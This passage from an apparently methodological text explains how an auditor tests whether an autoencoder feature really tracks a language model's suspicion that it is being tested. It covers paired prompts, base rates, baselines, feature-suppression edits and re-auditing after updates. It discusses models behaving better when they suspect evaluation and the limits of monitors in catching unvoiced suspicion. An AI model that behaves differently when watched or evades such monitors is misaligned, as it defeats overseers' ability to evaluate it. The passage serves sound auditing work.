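The first two rows fit the claim, but the last row suggests that the feature responds to requests that look artificial, whether or not the model suspects anything. Šekrst and Geld raised the same possibility about natural language autoencoders. To separate the two explanations, the auditor takes 100 requests and makes two copies of each, one beginning "This is a test, not a real request" and the other "This is a real request, not a test". The notices use nearly the same words, and the rest of the request is unchanged. If the feature tracks suspicion, it should usually be more active in the first copy. This happens in 58 of the 100 pairs. A hundred coin tosses would give at least 58 heads about 7% of the time, so the result is little evidence that the feature tracks suspicion. The model may also have disbelieved the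 notices, which the auditor can check by asking it afterwards.

Even an accurate feature can give many false alarms when suspicion is rare. If the model voices suspicion in 100 of 10,000 transcripts, the feature will be active in about 85 of those 100 and in 99 of the other 9,900, so fewer than half of its alarms will be correct.

**Baselines.** The auditor next checks whether a simpler method would work as well. A search for words such as "test" and "evaluation" finds nearly all the transcripts in which the model voices suspicion, because the auditor chose those transcripts for what the model wrote. The feature can be more useful than a word search only if it also detects suspicion that the model does not mention. Testing this requires labels from another source, such as a model trained to believe it is being tested and not to say so.

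Another baseline is a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activity without an autoencoder. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend giving the probe the same labelled examples as the feature. They cite a benchmark on controlling which language a model writes in, where a direction calculated from average activity scored 84.5 and the autoencoder's version scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the gap may not come entirely from the autoencoder. The auditor should also include random features, since random baselines have sometimes scored nearly as well as trained ones.

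**Intervention.** If suspicion makes the model behave better, suppressing the feature during tests should make it behave worse. The auditor must change only the feature. Replacing the model's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction would also remove e, the part that the autoencoder fails to capture, and that alone might change behaviour. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an edit that avoids this:

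h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

where z is the list of feature coefficients before the edit and z′ is the list after it. If the feature has a coefficient of 3 and the auditor sets it to 0, the edit subtracts three times the feature's direction and leaves everything else in place.

Suppose the model breaks a rule in 20 of 500 tests with no features suppressed, in 45 with the feature under audit suppressed, and in an average of 25 when the auditor instead suppresses other features chosen at random. Those other features must be as active in the tests as the audited one, because suppressing an inactive feature does nothing. The model's success at coding should also stay the same, since a damaged model might break rules by accident. If both conditions hold, the result supports the claim that the audited feature affects the model's behavior in tests.

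Editing a feature can change the model's answer even if the model does not normally use the feature in this way. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which an edit changes the answer through a path that is normally inactive. An edit can also leave the answer unchanged even though the model normally uses the feature, if the model has a backup for it, like the backup heads in GPT-2.

The tests did not support the developer's claim about the feature, but the auditor can record a narrower one: "In this version of the model, on English coding tasks, the feature is active in 85% of transcripts in which the model voices suspicion, in 1% of ordinary ones, and in 90% of real requests that look artificial. Suppressing it raises rule-breaking in tests from 4% to 9%." The record should name the autoencoder, layer and threshold, and list any other features with the same description. The auditor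 should not treat an inactive feature as evidence that the model suspects nothing, because the tests covered only suspicion that the model voiced, and the feature was inactive in 15% of those transcripts.

When the developer releases a new version, the auditor repeats the measurements with the same prompts, threshold and autoencoder. The auditor first runs the old model again to see how much the results vary by chance, as McCamant and Ernst did when they compared a version with itself. If the feature is active in 84% of the old model's suspicious transcripts in the rerun, but in only 55% of the new model's, chance is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

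The requests that look artificial help the auditor find the cause. If the feature's activity on these has also fallen, from 90% to about 50%, the old direction probably no longer represents the same thing, and the autoencoder's error may have grown. The developer then needs to train a new autoencoder, whose features will need new descriptions and a new audit. If activity on the artificial requests is still 90%, the feature probably still represents the same thing, and the new model may be voicing suspicion for reasons other than requests looking artificial. The auditor also needs to ask whether the developer used the feature in training. Training the model to keep the feature inactive could cause the same drop even if the model still suspects tests as often as before.
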